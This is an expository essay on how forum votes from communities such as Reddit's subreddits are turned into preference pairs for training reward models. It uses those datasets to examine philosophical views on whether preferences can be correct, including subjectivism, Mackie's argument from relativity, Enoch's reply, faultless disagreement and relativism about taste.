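# Differing preferences across online communities and whether subjective preferences have a single correct answer

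## Forum votes, preference data and the idea of a single correct answer

Online communities differ in what they upvote. Researchers have collected their votes into large datasets, mostly to train language models (programs that generate text) to give answers people like. The votes are also relevant to the old philosophical question of whether a preference can be correct or mistaken.

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical example, not real vote counts. A question about immigration appears in two sections of the discussion site Reddit, r/askliberal and r/Conservative, with the same two answers. One community prefers answer A to answer B and the other prefers B to A, which is the kind of ranking reversal at issue here.

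### From upvotes to preference pairs

Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Here, a community means the people who share a subreddit. Most subreddits start from a topic, but some form when members of an existing one break away over values or norms. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/History take similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers that cite their sources. A member writes a post, others comment on it, and readers vote each comment up or down. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Reddit publishes the scores but not the individual votes, so a dataset built on scores treats each community as a single judge.

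A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred. On Reddit, the post serves as the prompt and two of its comments as the responses. Developers want such pairs for the last stage of training a language model, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and finally adjust it towards the kind of response that people choose when they see two side by side.

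In *Lecture 8* of a course on the method, Lambert gives a practical reason for using comparisons: judging is far easier than producing. His example is a pair of machine-written poems about an optimistic goldfish. Many people who could not write the better poem can pick it out. Unlike a sum or a computer program, a poem cannot be checked against an answer, which leads Lambert to remark that "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer."

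The remark fairly describes why engineers collect preferences, but it is too strong as a description of the data. Developers also build preference pairs from mathematics problems, marking a correct solution as preferred to an incorrect one, as Lambert's own lecture explains. A file of preference pairs can therefore mix cases where one response is plainly right with cases where people merely liked one more, and the format doesn't distinguish them.

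Preference pairs from paid annotators are expensive, whereas forum votes already exist. Lambert puts a typical annotation contract at about $500,000, with much of the early work thrown away. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) built pairs from Reddit, Wikipedia and StackExchange. They trained models on these pairs before fine-tuning them on small purpose-made datasets, and found that the models then needed fewer purpose-made examples, even where the two kinds of data had little in common. They called the members of each pair "better" and "worse", a natural shorthand that leaves aside the question of whether subjective preferences have a single correct answer.

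### Why the later comment has to win

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. They used techniques from a 2022 paper on which Ethayarajh was first author. According to Stanford's documentation, one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but still has a higher score. Later datasets have borrowed this rule.

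If a comment posted at 9:00 has 40 votes and one posted at 10:00 has 100, the two make a pair, with the later comment marked as preferred, because it leads despite having had an hour less in front of readers. If the totals were reversed, the comments would not make a pair, because the earlier one may be better liked or may only have had more readers.

A little arithmetic explains the asymmetry. Treat a comment's votes as the number of people who read it multiplied by the share of readers who approve. If 1,000 people read the 9:00 comment and 100 voted for it, its approval is 10 per cent. If only 200 people read the 10:00 comment and 40 voted for it, its approval is 20 per cent, and the comment with fewer votes is the one readers liked more. Nothing of the kind can happen when the later comment leads. More votes from fewer readers always means a higher share. The inference needs the earlier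 comment really to have had more readers, and Stanford's documentation is suitably cautious, describing the winning comment as "ostensibly" preferred. (One line of the documentation gives the time order the other way round. The explanation and the data fields both require the preferred comment to be the later one.)

A drawback of this rule is that the first comment in a thread can never be the preferred one in a pair, however good it is, because no comment came before it. An excellent first answer appears in the data only as the less preferred comment, and only if a later one outscores it.

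Stanford's documentation recommends training only on pairs in which the preferred comment has at least twice the score of the other. Kumar and colleagues made this a requirement for ComPRed, their dataset of Reddit pairs, and dropped every pair with a ratio below 2. The pair in the example, with 100 votes against 40, has a ratio of 2.5 and satisfies both. A pair in which a later comment has 60 votes and an earlier one has 40 would be included in the Stanford dataset but not in ComPRed.

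It is less clear how much the margin matters. On cooking questions, the Stanford team found that a model trained on fewer pairs with wide margins predicted close votes more accurately than one trained on all the pairs. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted StackExchange pairs into four groups by the gap in votes, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, and trained a model on each. On one test of human choices between chatbot answers, the four models scored between 62.3 and 63.1 per cent. On another benchmark, the model trained on the narrowest gaps scored 79.9 per cent, against 84 to 86 for the others, but on a third it scored highest. The Stanford and *WorldPM* results can both be true, because the Stanford team measured how well a model predicts votes in the same forum, while the *WorldPM* team measured how well the training carries over to other material.

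Several larger collections have followed. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023) covers StackExchange as well as Reddit. *PrefPalette* (2025) draws 10,000 pairs from each of 680 subreddits, about 6.8 million in total. Wang, Lin and colleagues used about 15 million pairs from StackExchange. They dropped the timing rule, accepted any difference in net votes as a preference, and counted the questioner's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, including upvotes for jokes and for short stories on r/WritingPrompts, and decisions by editors, judges and patent examiners.

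The choice of forums deserves as much attention as the choice of rule. The Stanford team wanted subreddits where answers "had to be rooted in some objectivity", and gave r/askscience as an example and r/AskAmericans as a counterexample. Kumar and colleagues instead picked sets of related subreddits whose values and norms they expected to diverge. Neither dataset is therefore a neutral sample for estimating how often communities disagree.

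### One score for every judge

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a score that predicts which one is preferred. The standard way of getting from comparisons to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

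The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A has 2 and B has 1, it is about 0.73; if A has 4 and B has 1, it is about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if A won and 1.31 if B won, so reducing the penalty moves the scores towards the judges' choices.

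The formula is widely used. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues list OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants and Meta's Llama 3 among the projects that relied on it.

The model's score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who is judging. In the immigration example, s(A) must be greater than s(B) to predict that r/askliberal will usually choose A, but s(B) must be greater than s(A) to predict that r/Conservative will usually choose B. No pair of scores can satisfy both conditions, and with equally many records from each community, the best fit is a tie that describes neither. The only change Kumar and colleagues make is to put the name of the subreddit before the prompt, so that the score becomes s(community, A). The difference between the scores for A and B can then be positive for one community and negative for the other,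 so the model can predict both preferences.

People can use the original formula without believing in a single correct answer. Its output is a probability, and it does not specify where the uncertainty comes from. A figure of 0.73 is equally consistent with a population in which each person would choose A 73 times in 100 and one in which 73 per cent of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. In the second case the disagreement is stable and may be principled, but the model treats it the same way as wavering. Spangher and colleagues make a similar choice explicitly. They split preference into parts that a community shares and a remainder that they label "noise & personal preference", so the same term covers both a reader's considered taste and an accidental click.

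Decision theory offers a better, though still inadequate, defence of the single score. Lambert traces the practice to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which a single numerical function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert doubts that the preferences in these datasets satisfy the axioms, since they drift over time and depend on how the question is framed. Even if they did, the theorem concerns only one agent's preferences, so it does not support the separate assumption that thousands of people share one function.

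### Two meanings of "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" ordinarily means the label used to check a prediction. For forum data, the label records which of two comments the community voted higher. The Stanford team report that a model reaches 72 to 73 per cent accuracy on their data, meaning that it picked the higher-voted comment that often. That comment may not be the better or true one, and the team warn that the preferred response is "not necessarily the more factual one".

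Which response a group prefers is an empirical fact, though it may be hard to measure and votes may measure it badly. Kumar and colleagues say that many of their questions are subjective and "do not have a reference answer", but in their experiments they ask judges to predict which of two responses would get more upvotes in a named subreddit, and that prediction can be right or wrong. A liberal could correctly predict which response r/Conservative would prefer without liking it.

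The dispute is about which response is *better*. A single ground truth in this sense would be one ranking of the responses that is correct for everyone. For some prompts, few people doubt that such a ranking exists. Wang, Lin and colleagues use this distinction to divide some of their tests into objective and subjective ones. The objective tests compare a correct solution to a mathematics or programming problem with an incorrect one, while the subjective tests record the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or another AI model. With more training data, their largest model kept improving on the objective tests but did not improve on the subjective ones.

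The flat results on subjective questions could mean that there was no correct ranking to learn, but they could also mean that length and formatting distracted the judges from one. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect a clash of styles, since their model had come to put less weight on length and formatting while some of the judges still rewarded both. After they corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, though additional training data still brought no gain.

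A ranking reversal likewise does not establish that no single ranking is correct, although researchers often draw that conclusion. If r/askliberal prefers A and r/Conservative prefers B, it follows only that no single ranking *describes* what both communities prefer. To conclude that no single ranking is *correct* requires a further premise that ties being correct to being preferred. For example, two forums might reward different figures for the number of people who entered a country last year, and at least one of the figures would be wrong. Agreement between forums does not show that an answer is correct either, since every forum on the site could reward the same false figure.

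Three views differ on whether any such premise holds for preferences. Subjectivism is the view that a preference is a state of the person who has it and that no further fact could make it correct, so neither subreddit can be mistaken in liking the answer it likes. Relativism is the view that a judgment of what is better is true or false only relative to a person's or community's standard, so "A is better" may be true by the standard of r/askliberal and false by that of r/Conservative. The single-standard view is that one standard applies to everyone and that disagreement comes from error, ignorance or differing circumstances. On this view, either at least one of the two forums has ranked the answers wrongly or they were, in effect, answering different questions.

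## The case that preferences have no correct answer

The argument for subjectivism can start with what a preference is, before considering how many people share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a comparative evaluation by an agent, either a person or a group. This evaluation concerns value rather than fact, and the entry distinguishes it from the claim that X is better than Y in some impersonal sense. For example, "Mary prefers tea to coffee" describes Mary, so it differs from "Tea is better than coffee," which doesn't mention her.

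Someone who says that Mary prefers tea can be wrong, but subjectivists conclude that her preference itself cannot be wrong, because it is not a claim.

### Faulty but not false

Preferences can still be at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer gives her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and another 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents more. She now has the stamp she brought and 30 cents less, and she is willing to go round again. (The scheme works only if there is always some sum she will pay for the next swap, however much she has already lost.)

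Something is wrong with her three preferences, but nothing in the story determines which one is wrong, since she could end her losses by reversing any one of them. Inconsistent beliefs are different because the facts determine which of them is false, even if nobody knows the facts yet.

The demand for consistency also applies to one agent at a time. Nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at once, but r/askliberal can prefer A while r/Conservative prefers B without either being inconsistent. Beliefs are different. In an example from Tersman (2022), Jane thinks that the Earth is more than four thousand years old and Eric denies it, so one of them is wrong even if each is consistent.

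Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". A sensible person changes a belief that does not match the world, because the belief is wrong, whereas a desire that does not match the world is merely unsatisfied, and the person may try to change the world instead. Someone who wants a quiet street and lives on a noisy one has not made an error. This idea supports a position that goes back to David Hume, who argued that reason alone cannot oppose passion. His followers hold that a preference can be rationally criticized only if it conflicts with the person's other preferences or if the person derived it from them through a false belief.

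Some critics answer that preferences are a kind of belief. David Lewis and others replied that this conflicts with standard theories of rational decision. Even if Lewis is right, a preference that isn't a belief might still meet or fail a standard, just as a chess move can be bad without being false. The subjectivist will say that chess players share an aim, but people who rank comments may not.

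### From "I prefer it" to "it is better"

An opponent can accept all this about preferring and still hold that the judgment "A is the better answer" is true or false. Subjectivists must therefore explain that judgment too. The classic explanations come from A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson, who began publishing on the subject in the 1930s.

Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that value words add nothing to the factual content of a sentence. Telling a man that he was wrong to steal some money is saying, in a tone of horror, that he stole it. Ayer treated "beautiful" and "hideous" the same way. A critic can point out a work's features and try to make readers share a response to them, but has no further fact to report.

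Ayer distinguished expressing a feeling from describing it. A man can express boredom by his tone of voice without saying that he is bored. On this view, "A is better" expresses a preference for A but does not mean "I prefer A". Ayer also rejected the idea that calling a thing good means that the speaker or the public approves of it. Someone can say without contradiction that the public approves of a thing that is not good.

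One objection is that people argue about value. G. E. Moore had pointed out that if value judgments only described the speaker's feelings, a man who called thrift a virtue and a man who called it a vice could both be right, and would have nothing to dispute. Ayer admitted that the two men do not contradict each other on his own theory either, but he replied that people never really dispute questions of value. In his view, they argue about facts, such as somebody's motives or the effects of an action, and if they agree on the facts and still differ, they run out of arguments and turn to abuse. He challenged doubters to invent a counterexample.

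Readers of long comment threads may recognise Ayer's picture of how arguments end, but people can also run out of arguments about something that has a right answer. His main support was his criterion that a statement has factual meaning only if some possible observation would bear on whether it is true, with an exemption for statements that are true by definition. Anyone who rejects this criterion loses the main reason for accepting his conclusion.

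In *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) argued that people can really disagree about values, and he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, as doctors may disagree about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, as when two friends want to dine together but at different restaurants.

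Most serious arguments involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. A union that wants higher wages and a company that refuses may also disagree about the cost of living. Stevenson thought the clash of attitudes determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. What the company paid fifty years ago is irrelevant, because knowing it would not change what either side wants. If the company gives way, the union stops arguing, even if they still disagree about the cost of living.

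Two people who disagree about whether voters will support a tax disagree in belief, even though their beliefs are about attitudes. Two people who predict a subreddit's votes differently also disagree in belief.

Stevenson's definition of disagreement requires that neither party be content to leave the other's attitude alone, a condition that many ranking reversals may not meet. Members of two subreddits who never read each other's threads can have opposite preferences without disagreeing in his sense. In *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer propose a different test. They hold that people with diverging attitudes disagree only if a common project gives at least one of them a reason to change their mind. Two forums with different preferences may not disagree by either test.

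Stevenson also suggested that communities diverge because people praise and blame one another, and each judgment slightly shifts the attitudes of those who hear it. Members of one community therefore grow more alike, while people in widely separated communities influence each other less. He offered this as a general observation, not a study's finding, but it fits a forum whose members can see what others have upvoted. If he was right, two forums can develop opposite preferences without anyone making an error.

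### The argument from disagreement

Applied to forum votes, the subjectivist's argument has four steps:

1. Communities rank the same responses differently.
2. Their votes record their preferences.
3. Neither side need be misinformed or answering a different question.
4. If nobody is mistaken, no single ranking is correct for everyone.

The conclusion is that no single ranking is correct for everyone, at least where communities differ in this way. Data can confirm or refute the first two steps. The third is partly empirical, since researchers can find out what people believe and how they understood a question. The fourth is a matter of logic, because if one ranking were correct for everyone, any community with a different ranking would be mistaken. This holds even if the correct ranking were a tie, since a community that strictly preferred either answer would then be wrong. Relativists accept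 this step too, and call a dispute in which neither side is mistaken a faultless disagreement.

The jump from disagreement to the conclusion that there is no correct answer dates back to antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people disagree about whether a thing is good or bad and concluded that "there is nothing by nature good or bad".

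In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) explains why disagreement alone does not show that there is no correct answer. He defends moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them. The ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and people today think it wrong, but this shows only that people have not always agreed. The Greeks may have been mistaken, just as a forum can be mistaken about an immigration figure.

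The argument would be valid with the added premise that neither the Greeks nor their modern critics are mistaken. But Enoch sees no reason to accept that premise unless one has already rejected realism.

The third step above looks more modest, since it says only that neither side need have its facts wrong or be answering a different question. But the fourth step requires that neither side be mistaken in any way. Two people could have all the facts, understand the question in the same way and still be wrong about which answer is better, if there is a truth about that. The subjectivist therefore has to add that a preference can be wrong only because of false information or a misunderstood question. That claim is very nearly subjectivism itself, so if its only support is that communities vote differently, the argument begs the question.

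Subjectivists also support the claim that preferences have no correct answer by appealing to direction of fit and to Ayer's and Stevenson's accounts of value judgments. But these arguments don't depend on disagreement. If every subreddit preferred the same answer, a subjectivist would still deny that the preference was correct, just as a universal liking for sugar would not make sugar the correct thing to like. Researchers who infer from ranking reversals that there is no correct answer are therefore relying mostly on philosophy, and the votes provide little support for their conclusion.

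The words "need be" also blur the difference between what is possible and what is true of a particular case. Stevenson imagined two people arguing about whether public relief for the poor would be good. They could agree about all its consequences and still differ because one was sympathetic and the other cold, or because one was poor and the other rich. He declined to say how often this happens. The possibility shows that information might not bring agreement, but it doesn't show that r/askliberal and r/Conservative agree about the effects of immigration and differ only in what they value.

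### Mackie's inference and Enoch's reply

J. L. Mackie's argument from relativity, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), is that subjectivity is the best explanation for disagreement. He did not assume, as Sextus did, that disagreement entails subjectivity.

Mackie's example is two cultures that disagree about monogamy. One explanation is that there is an objective truth about monogamy and one culture has less access to it. The other is that each culture's moral judgments reflect its way of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Mackie thought the second explanation better, especially since moral disagreements are so hard to resolve. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity*, he claims that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round.

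Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) distinguishes Mackie's view from Ayer's. Ayer thought that people who make moral judgments are only expressing emotion, so they cannot be in error, whereas Mackie thought that moral judgments claim an objective truth that does not exist, so they are always false. On that reading of Mackie, both cultures are mistaken about monogamy. He would conclude that no ranking is correct for everyone, but he would reject the idea that nobody has made a mistake.

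One of Enoch's replies is that some apparent moral disagreements come from different factual beliefs. For example, cultures that treat their dead differently may share the same moral principles but disagree about what happens after death. Enoch doesn't think this explains every case, and neither did Mackie. Teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain, for instance, would probably not make him respect human rights.

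Enoch lists explanations that a realist can accept for the disagreements that remain. Moral questions are difficult, and people reason badly, fail to imagine other people's positions, and fall for manipulation. Most importantly, they have interests at stake. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger, for example, have argued that people should give almost all their money to famine relief. If they are right, nearly everyone has a strong motive not to see it, since seeing it would mean giving up most of what they own or admitting to a terrible wrong. Enoch adds that it would be surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it. Moral views tend to follow interests, as one would expect if interests distort them.

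This also explains why mathematicians disagree less than moralists, since little in mathematicians' lives usually depends on whether a conjecture is true. When a scientific question does affect people's interests, as evolution does for some creationists, disagreement is common.

Enoch's last point is that how good an explanation looks depends on what one already believes. Someone with independent reasons to accept moral realism will find explanations of disagreement by error more plausible than someone without such reasons will. He concludes that Mackie's argument has limited force by itself. He admits that his explanations are only sketches, and that realism would be somewhat better off if moral agreement were widespread. The reply succeeds in its limited aim of showing that disagreement is compatible with a correct answer.

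The reply is much weaker for matters of taste. Hardly anyone's livelihood or conscience depends on which of two jokes is funnier, so self-interest cannot explain much of the disagreement about jokes. If self-interest were the main source of disagreement, people should agree when the stakes are low, as they do in mathematics. But people still disagree about jokes, and the simplest explanation is that different people find different things funny. Few people start out as realists about humour, so prior beliefs also count against explaining the disagreement as error. And Enoch's realism requires only that some moral truths be objective, so he can agree with the subjectivist about jokes.

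Mackie's inference is therefore safer for taste than for morals, but it can still fail, because inexperience and prejudice can distort a reader's judgment even when nothing is at stake. This is one reason Hume looked for a standard of taste. The result for jokes also doesn't carry over to immigration. Political questions involve disputed facts, interests, and people with reasons to manipulate opinion, which is everything Enoch's explanations require. Political reversals attract the most attention, but they are the weakest evidence that there is no correct answer.

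### Reasons, regrets and false beliefs

People give reasons for their preferences, regret some of them and revise others. This looks odd if there is nothing to get right.

Preferences that rest on false beliefs are the easiest case for the subjectivist. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a model in 1977 that separates the two components. Write u(w) for how much a person values a complete way things might turn out, w. The value of an option X is then the average of u over the outcomes in which X is true, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is:

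U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses fluoride toothpaste to illustrate how a preference can depend on a belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman values healthy teeth at 10 and a cavity at 0, and takes off 1 for the taste of fluoride. She thinks the chance of a cavity is 10 per cent with fluoride and 40 per cent without. Fluoride toothpaste is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to her, and plain toothpaste 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she prefers fluoride. Now she reads a false claim that fluoride does nothing, and puts the chance at 40 per cent either way. Fluoride toothpaste falls to 5 and plain toothpaste stays at 6, so her preference reverses even though what she values, u, has not changed.

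The subjectivist can reply that only her belief about fluoride is false, and that correcting it will restore her old preference without anyone having to call the preference itself false. This reply is sound, but it means that subjectivism protects only the preferences that remain once the beliefs are right. If a cooking forum votes up a method of storing food because members wrongly think it safe, their preference is open to correction. Some philosophers give special authority to the preferences people would have with full information and clear reasoning, but according to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to find out what those would be.

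Some revisions don't come from new information. Children grow out of their favourite activities, and it would be strange to say that only their beliefs about those activities have changed. In such cases u itself seems to change, though the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences could explain even addiction and fashion. Subjectivists answer that such a change doesn't correct a mistake, because an adult who no longer enjoys hide-and-seek has not discovered that the game was never fun.

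The reasons people give for their preferences are harder to explain on this view. Stevenson described a couple deciding how to spend an evening. One wants to go to the cinema and mentions that a Greta Garbo film is showing. The other wants to go to the symphony and mentions that Arturo Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Each offers a fact in the hope of changing what the other wants. Stevenson compared this with saying "close the door" and adding "we'll catch cold". The risk of catching cold is a reason to obey but not evidence that the command is true, because commands are not true or false.

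The comparison explains why people give reasons, but makes it hard to say what a *bad* reason is. On Stevenson's account, a belief is relevant to a dispute if it is likely to change someone's attitude. Suppose readers turn against answer A because they learn that a politician they dislike has praised it. The news changes their attitude, so it counts as relevant, yet most people would call it a poor reason for thinking the answer worse. A subjectivist can also call it poor, but only to express a further attitude, towards being persuaded in that way. Stevenson expected some readers to object that they wanted truth to guide them, not influence. He replied that he did not understand what such a truth would be about, which will not satisfy readers who think they do understand it.

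Criticism of a preference can also come from the person who has it. An addict may prefer smoking to not smoking and also wish that she did not have this preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the wish a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. It allows a subjectivist to say that something has gone wrong by the addict's own standards, without appealing to a standard for everyone. Similarly, a forum member may upvote angry comments and wish that he did not enjoy them. But the wish is only another preference. If no preference is correct, the subjectivist can say that the forum member sides with the wish against the enjoyment, or would like to, but not that he *ought* to.

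The philosopher Elijah Millgram tells of a car salesman who makes himself want the useless extras he has to sell. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted, but he does not act on his desire because he remembers how he acquired it. The story suggests that people do not treat their preferences as bare facts about themselves, since they can disown a preference because of how they came to have it. This is a problem for the view that a preference is only a feeling. It is less of a problem for subjectivism, because Millgram concludes that the salesman's desire was never genuine, not that it was false.

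## The case that an answer is right only relative to a community

Two friends share a bowl of chili. One says "This is tasty" and the other says "No, it isn't." They seem to contradict each other, but most people would hesitate to say that either is mistaken. Subjectivists such as Ayer deny that either sentence is true or false. Relativists say that each sentence is true or false, but only relative to a standard.

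One reason to think judgments of taste can be true or false is that people treat them like other statements. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, points out that when one rider on a roller coaster says "This is fun!", another can answer "That's not true!" The same answer to "Whee!" would be bizarre, though both remarks express pleasure. People also reason with judgments of taste. From "If the ride has a loop, it is fun" and "The ride has a loop," they conclude "The ride is fun." It is hard to see how that argument could be valid if its conclusion only expressed pleasure.

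### A proof that somebody is wrong

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) gave the puzzle its usual name. In a faultless disagreement, one person believes what another denies, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the paintings and have thought about them. Perhaps each has the view she ought to have and would be wrong to change it. Kölbel does not claim that every disagreement about taste is faultless. A man who thinks one film star is prettier than another because he has forgotten what the second looked like has made a mistake that a photograph would correct.

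Kölbel then gives a short proof that faultless disagreement is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he is not, Olivia does. Either way, one of them has made a mistake. Besides ordinary logic, the proof assumes that "It is true that Matisse is better" holds exactly when Matisse is better, and that it is a mistake to believe what is not true.

A realist accepts the proof and concludes that one of the two women is wrong, even if nobody could ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores an obvious difference between topics. People who disagree about how many people are in a room assume that somebody has miscounted, but nobody calls for an investigation when people disagree about whether sardines are tasty. A milder realist grants that both women did everything they should have done but maintains that one of them still has a false belief. Kölbel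 finds this puzzling because a flawless method could then lead to a false conclusion. A defender of a single standard could reply that no real critic's method is flawless.

Others accept the proof but deny that Olivia and Felicity disagree. Philosophers usually call this view contextualism, though Kölbel calls it "indexical relativism".

### "Better by our standards"

Suppose someone asks why the Western Roman Empire fell and gets two replies. Answer A is two thousand words long, with citations. Answer B is one lively paragraph. Ana, from r/AskHistorians, where members expect sources, says, "A is better." Ben, from r/History, says, "No, B is better."

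According to contextualism, the standard that "better" refers to depends on the speaker's situation, much as the place that "local" refers to does. On this view, Ana is saying that A is better by the standards of r/AskHistorians, and Ben is saying that B is better by those of r/History. Both can be right, but then Ben's "No" doesn't deny what Ana said. Lasersohn compares a case in which John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor!" Her "No" is out of place because he was talking about himself and she is talking about herself. Contextualism makes Ben's reply odd in the same way, so critics object that it eliminates the disagreement.

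Kölbel makes a similar point with only one person, who believes on Monday that Matisse is better and also that he prefers Matisse. He looks at more paintings on Tuesday, and by Wednesday he has changed his mind. He now wants to say that his belief that Matisse is better was false, but that his belief about his own preference was true, since he did prefer Matisse on Monday. He could not say this if "Matisse is better" meant only "I prefer Matisse".

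The contextualist can try to restore the disagreement by saying that both speakers are talking about one group that includes them. Lasersohn replies with another roller coaster example, in which Mary says that the ride isn't fun and John says that it is. If "fun" meant fun for most of their group, John could prove his point with a survey, but no survey would convince Mary that a ride she hated was fun.

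The group also has to keep growing. In a draft of his 2014 book *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2012) imagines that Sal calls some licorice tasty and Sam disagrees. Sarah, who has been hiding in the bushes, disagrees too. Later Jim watches a video of the scene and says that the licorice is not tasty. To count them all as disagreeing with Sal, the contextualist must include them in the group whose tastes Sal was describing. Sal would then need to know the tastes of an indefinite number of strangers before he could call anything tasty.

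These objections are weaker against contextualism about forums than against contextualism about licorice. MacFarlane allows that people sometimes mean "tasty to me", and show it by falling back on "I only meant that it tasted good to me" when someone objects. Ana might well say, likewise, that she only meant that A is the sort of answer r/AskHistorians wants. Ben could agree with that and still prefer B, in which case contextualism describes their exchange correctly and they never disagreed. This is a natural reading of many ranking reversals between forums with different purposes. It is less natural for the immigration question, since few members of r/askliberal would accept that their preferred answer is merely better for liberals.

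### Adding a judge

Relativists hold that Ana and Ben are discussing the same proposition, which is true or false only relative to a standard. Lasersohn gives this idea a formal shape. Semanticists already let the truth of a proposition vary with the time and the possible world, a world being a complete way things might be. "It is raining in Boston" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday without changing its content. Lasersohn adds a third variable, the judge. Write

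T(p, j, t, w)

for "p is true relative to judge j, at time t, in world w". If p is the proposition that A is better than B, then T holds when j is Ana and fails when j is Ben, with t and w the same. Two propositions contradict each other if no choice of judge, time and world makes both true. No judge can make it true both that A is better than B and that B is better than A, so Ben really does contradict Ana. Yet each of them says something true with themselves as judge.

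Lasersohn argues that the facts of the conversation do not determine who the judge is, because if they did, every remark about taste would be objectively true or false. People normally judge from their own point of view, but they can adopt someone else's. A father who says the merry-go-round was fun may mean that it was fun for his two-year-old. Someone who adopts nobody's point of view can still understand the sentence, but cannot call it true or false.

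Kölbel reaches a similar position by revising the second assumption of his proof. He proposes that the mistake is believing something that is not true from *one's own* perspective, which neither Olivia nor Felicity has done. He also explains why a language would allow such judgments. Calling sardines tasty normally goes with wanting to eat them, and people differ in what it suits them to eat, so it would be "crazy" to require everyone to agree. The judgments still have rules, and someone who in normal conditions calls chocolate ice cream delicious but denies having any inclination to eat it has not mastered the word.

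MacFarlane's theory differs over what happens when tastes change. As a child, he told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. He no longer likes them, and he would now take the remark back rather than say it was true when he made it. He concludes that the truth of such a remark depends on the standard of whoever assesses it, including the speaker later, and calls this assessment sensitivity. MacFarlane explains in *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity* that contextualists and relativists typically agree about when a person may assert something but differ about when the person must retract it.

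If Ben later joins r/AskHistorians and comes to prefer A, his old remark can stand under contextualism, because B was the better answer by the standard he was using, but under relativism he has to withdraw it. It seems he could say either "I was wrong about that answer," which fits relativism, or "It was a good answer for r/History," which fits contextualism, so the right theory may vary with the conversation.

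Relativism does not preserve everything about disagreement either. MacFarlane says that when two people hold contradictory beliefs about taste, no single standpoint makes both beliefs accurate, though each can be accurate from the believer's own. In a disagreement about the age of the earth, the two beliefs cannot both be accurate in this way. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* bases an objection on this difference. Disagreement ordinarily gives people a reason, at least sometimes, to revise their beliefs, but the paper concludes that a faultless disagreement never gives either side such a reason. MacFarlane can reply that people still have a motive to argue, because they want to change each other's tastes. But Stevenson had already explained such arguments as clashes of attitude, without appealing to relative truth.

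### What people say about beauty

*The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have cited the same kind of exchange as evidence for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. It therefore helps to know whether people outside philosophy think such judgments can be correct.

*De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each person described something they found very beautiful and then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Given three answers to choose from, only 7 per cent said that one of the two was correct and the other was not, while 41 per cent said that both were correct and 52 per cent said that neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness. The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from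 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia.

This counts against the claim that common sense recognises a single standard of beauty, but it gives relativism little support. "Both are correct" is roughly what a relativist would say, while "neither" is closer to Ayer's view. In East Asia 54 per cent chose "both", whereas in South America 68.8 per cent chose "neither".

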